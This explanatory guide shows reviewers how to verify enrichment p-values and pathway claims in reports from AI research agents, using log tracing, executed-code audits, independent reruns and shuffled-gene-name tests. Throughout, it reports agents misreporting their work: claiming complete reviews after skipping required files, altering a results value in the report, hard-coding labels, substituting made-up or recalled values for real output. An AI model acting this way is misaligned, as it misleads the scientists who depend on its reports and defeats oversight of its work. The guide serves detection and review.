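The corrected value in the table is the p-value multiplied by the number of tests, which is the harshest common correction. The more cautious test removes one gene from the overlap to penalise terms that only a few genes support. The DAVID website and *Integrative Bioinformatics Across Proliferative and Non-Proliferative Cell States Reveals Novel Cytokinesis Genes* both use this test.

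Dropped background genes could explain a p-value of 0.03 only if the program mistakenly shrank the background but left the selected list at 300 genes. Ziemann and colleagues found that some popular programs discard genes that belong to no gene set. If a small library covered only 2,050 of the 12,000 genes, the background would shrink to that number. The selected list has to come from the background, so it would shrink too. If it fell in proportion, to about 51 genes, the overlap of 20 would be even more surprising.

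The report itself may settle some of the other cases. If it names only six overlapping genes, the 20 is probably wrong. If it gives a normalised enrichment score, the p-value probably came from GSEA, and the agent combined the results of two methods in one sentence.

Another likely cause is a number taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers in papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*. Of the 53 that lacked proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but described a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a score for its own method that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind. They don't call the other six fabricated, because an agent may calculate a value and never save it. These papers were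 about physics, chemistry and machine learning, so the proportion may differ for enrichment reports.

Replacing 0.03 with the recomputed value is correct only if the four counts are right. If they are, the pathway has much stronger support than the reported p-value indicates. If the overlap was actually six genes, the p-value is 0.025, which would probably not remain significant after correction for thousands of gene sets.

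A p-value that matches the counts shows only that the arithmetic is consistent. The agent could have calculated it correctly from invented counts or from a gene set it typed from memory. If the report lists the 20 genes, a reader can look them up in the named release in a few minutes. If some aren't in the set, the agent may have used the wrong release or a remembered list.

The four counts can't reproduce a GSEA p-value, but some GSEA results are clearly impossible. For example, shuffling the labels of three treated and three untreated samples can't give a p-value below 0.05, because the labels can be arranged in only 20 ways. If a report gives 0.001 for this procedure, the stated method or the number must be wrong.

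### Follow the claim through the log

The log supports a pathway claim only if it contains commands that load the expression data, load the gene sets from a file or service, and run the test, along with an output row for that pathway. If the gene symbols appear only as text in the agent's script, the agent probably recalled them.

The report is a poor guide to what is in the log. In the 5,115 agent sessions covered by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), final reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Failing to mention that a required file wasn't read is more serious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete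 runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

To check a reported number, the reader has to find it in the enrichment table's row for the right pathway, not just somewhere in the log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching for the number alone accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers, because the same digits occur elsewhere. One reported result, 0.1000, matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. An enrichment table with thousands of rows could easily contain a value such as 0.03 many times.

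Their own checking program also compares the words around each number. It certified 85 numbers, and human annotators agreed with 78 of them. But in the final test sample, the annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the numbers that the program had not certified. If a check fails to find a number, that is therefore a reason to ask for its source, but only weak evidence that the number is false.

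A contradiction between the report and the results files is stronger evidence. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that reported an energy use of about 596 picojoules for a neural network after removing half of its connections. The results file gave 1,191.4 both before and after the removal. The agent had halved the number while writing the report, based on an assumption that its own calculation did not support.

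The reader should also check where the output values came from. Koch and colleagues have an AI judge search logs for failures including made-up or formulaic values in place of real output, use of a different method from the one required, and analysis of only some of the samples. With any of these failures, a script may still run without an error and produce a table of the right shape.

#### Counting only calculations that ran

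A script can import a statistics library without using it, or mention a hypergeometric test only in a comment. *DrugTargetWorld*, published in October 2026, describes an audit that excludes such cases. In each of 540 runs, an agent received a simulated biobank in which proteins had codes instead of names, and had to find the proteins that caused a heart disease.

The researchers used a program to examine the code each agent had executed. The program recorded which data the code read and which calculations it performed, and counted an analysis only if its calculation ran. One of these analyses was Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited variants that change a protein's level to test whether the protein affects the disease. The researchers also annotated the logs by a broader criterion, and the two methods gave quite different counts.

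| Runs out of 60 | Opened the genetic data | Audit found this type of calculation | Annotation named it as the main basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 41 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 29 | 50 |

Either count could be wrong. The audit recognises an analysis by typical patterns in the code, so it could miss one written unusually, and the researchers warn that their AI-assisted classifications may contain errors. Someone checking an enrichment log has the same problem, because an agent can write its own hypergeometric test without using the word "hypergeometric". But opening the right file alone clearly doesn't count as an analysis.

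The audit sorted the calculations into six broad types, such as regression and Mendelian randomisation. After correction for multiple tests, no type was associated with finding more of the causal proteins or naming fewer wrong ones.

A report can give the correct answer without the work to support it. In three runs, the models named exactly the right proteins and scored 75 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited simulated experiments that had reduced the proteins' levels. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B had only screened for correlations, which can't distinguish a cause of the disease from a consequence, and had hard-coded some of the required labels. All three received full marks for causal confidence and for the direction of treatment, because the scoring covered only the final claims.

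The choice of analysis may still matter, because the six types are broad, a good regression counts the same as a bad one, and each model ran only once per condition. But finding an executed enrichment test in a log shows only that the test ran. A reviewer still has to check the background, the gene sets and whether the conclusion used the result. In *DrugTargetWorld*, smaller models named 25 proteins as causes after their own experiments had shown that reducing them had no effect.

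### Rerun the analysis

A rerun is possible only if the agent kept enough information. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, propose judging an agent's work by what it did, which traceable sources support it, and how far anyone has tested the result. Their scale for testing has five stages, and each stage includes the requirements of those before it:

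- **V0:** the agent produced only text, such as a plan or an explanation.
- **V1:** it successfully ran a tool or some code.
- **V2:** someone else could replay the computation from the recorded inputs, settings, software, intermediate files and log.
- **V3:** the results also passed scientific checks suited to the task.
- **V4:** a new experiment tested the agent's claim.

The step from V1 to V2 gives a reviewer a rule for checking a report. An enrichment table with no library release shows at most that something ran, so the reviewer can treat its pathways as hypotheses until the agent supplies the release. Pham and Hy similarly argue that a benchmark shouldn't give full credit for a correct answer if the agent never used the required tools or nobody can replay its work. The stages apply to one use of a system, so a published V3 evaluation of an agent doesn't carry over to the agent's other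 reports.

However, V2 doesn't rule out recall. A script that contains a remembered gene set will give the same table on every replay. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes a related point about experiment-tracking software, which can confirm that a run is repeatable with its recorded settings, but not that these match the settings the agent reported.

An independent rerun avoids both problems. A person starts from the count matrix, downloads the named library release and runs a standard program instead of the agent's script. With the same gene list, background and library, the ORA counts should match exactly. GSEA p-values may differ slightly because the shuffling is random.

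The comparison should cover the whole table, because an agent could recall one pathway's name but not the overlaps of 40 pathways in a new experiment. If the tables differ, the reader should first check whether the two analyses used different releases, cut-offs or ways of matching gene names.

If the rerun supports the pathway, the scientist can use that result whether or not the agent computed its own. The rerun doesn't verify the parts of the report that nobody repeated.

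### Change the gene names and run the agent again

The most demanding check is to give the same agent the same prompt with edited data. This is probably excessive for one pathway in one paper, but a laboratory that plans to use an agent on 50 datasets has good reason to do it.

The reader should first rerun the agent a few times on the original file to see how much its answer varies when the data stay the same. They can then shuffle the gene names, as in the benchmark item, and see whether the agent stops reporting the pathway. A warning that the data look scrambled is also a good response.

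A single good response proves little if the agent recalls its answer only some of the time. An agent that recalls its answer in half its runs has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five in a row.

The reader can also replace the gene and pathway names with codes and have the agent repeat the analysis. If the agent picks the code for the pathway in the original report, it can reach that conclusion without knowing the names. If it finds the pathway only when the names are visible, and the independent rerun doesn't find it, the original claim probably came from memory.

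These tests show how the agent tends to behave, but the original report came from a different run. As Zhang and Li proved, a log can't show what the agent would have answered if the data had been different. An agent that passes all five shuffles may still have recalled its answer when it wrote the report, and the developer may have changed the model since.
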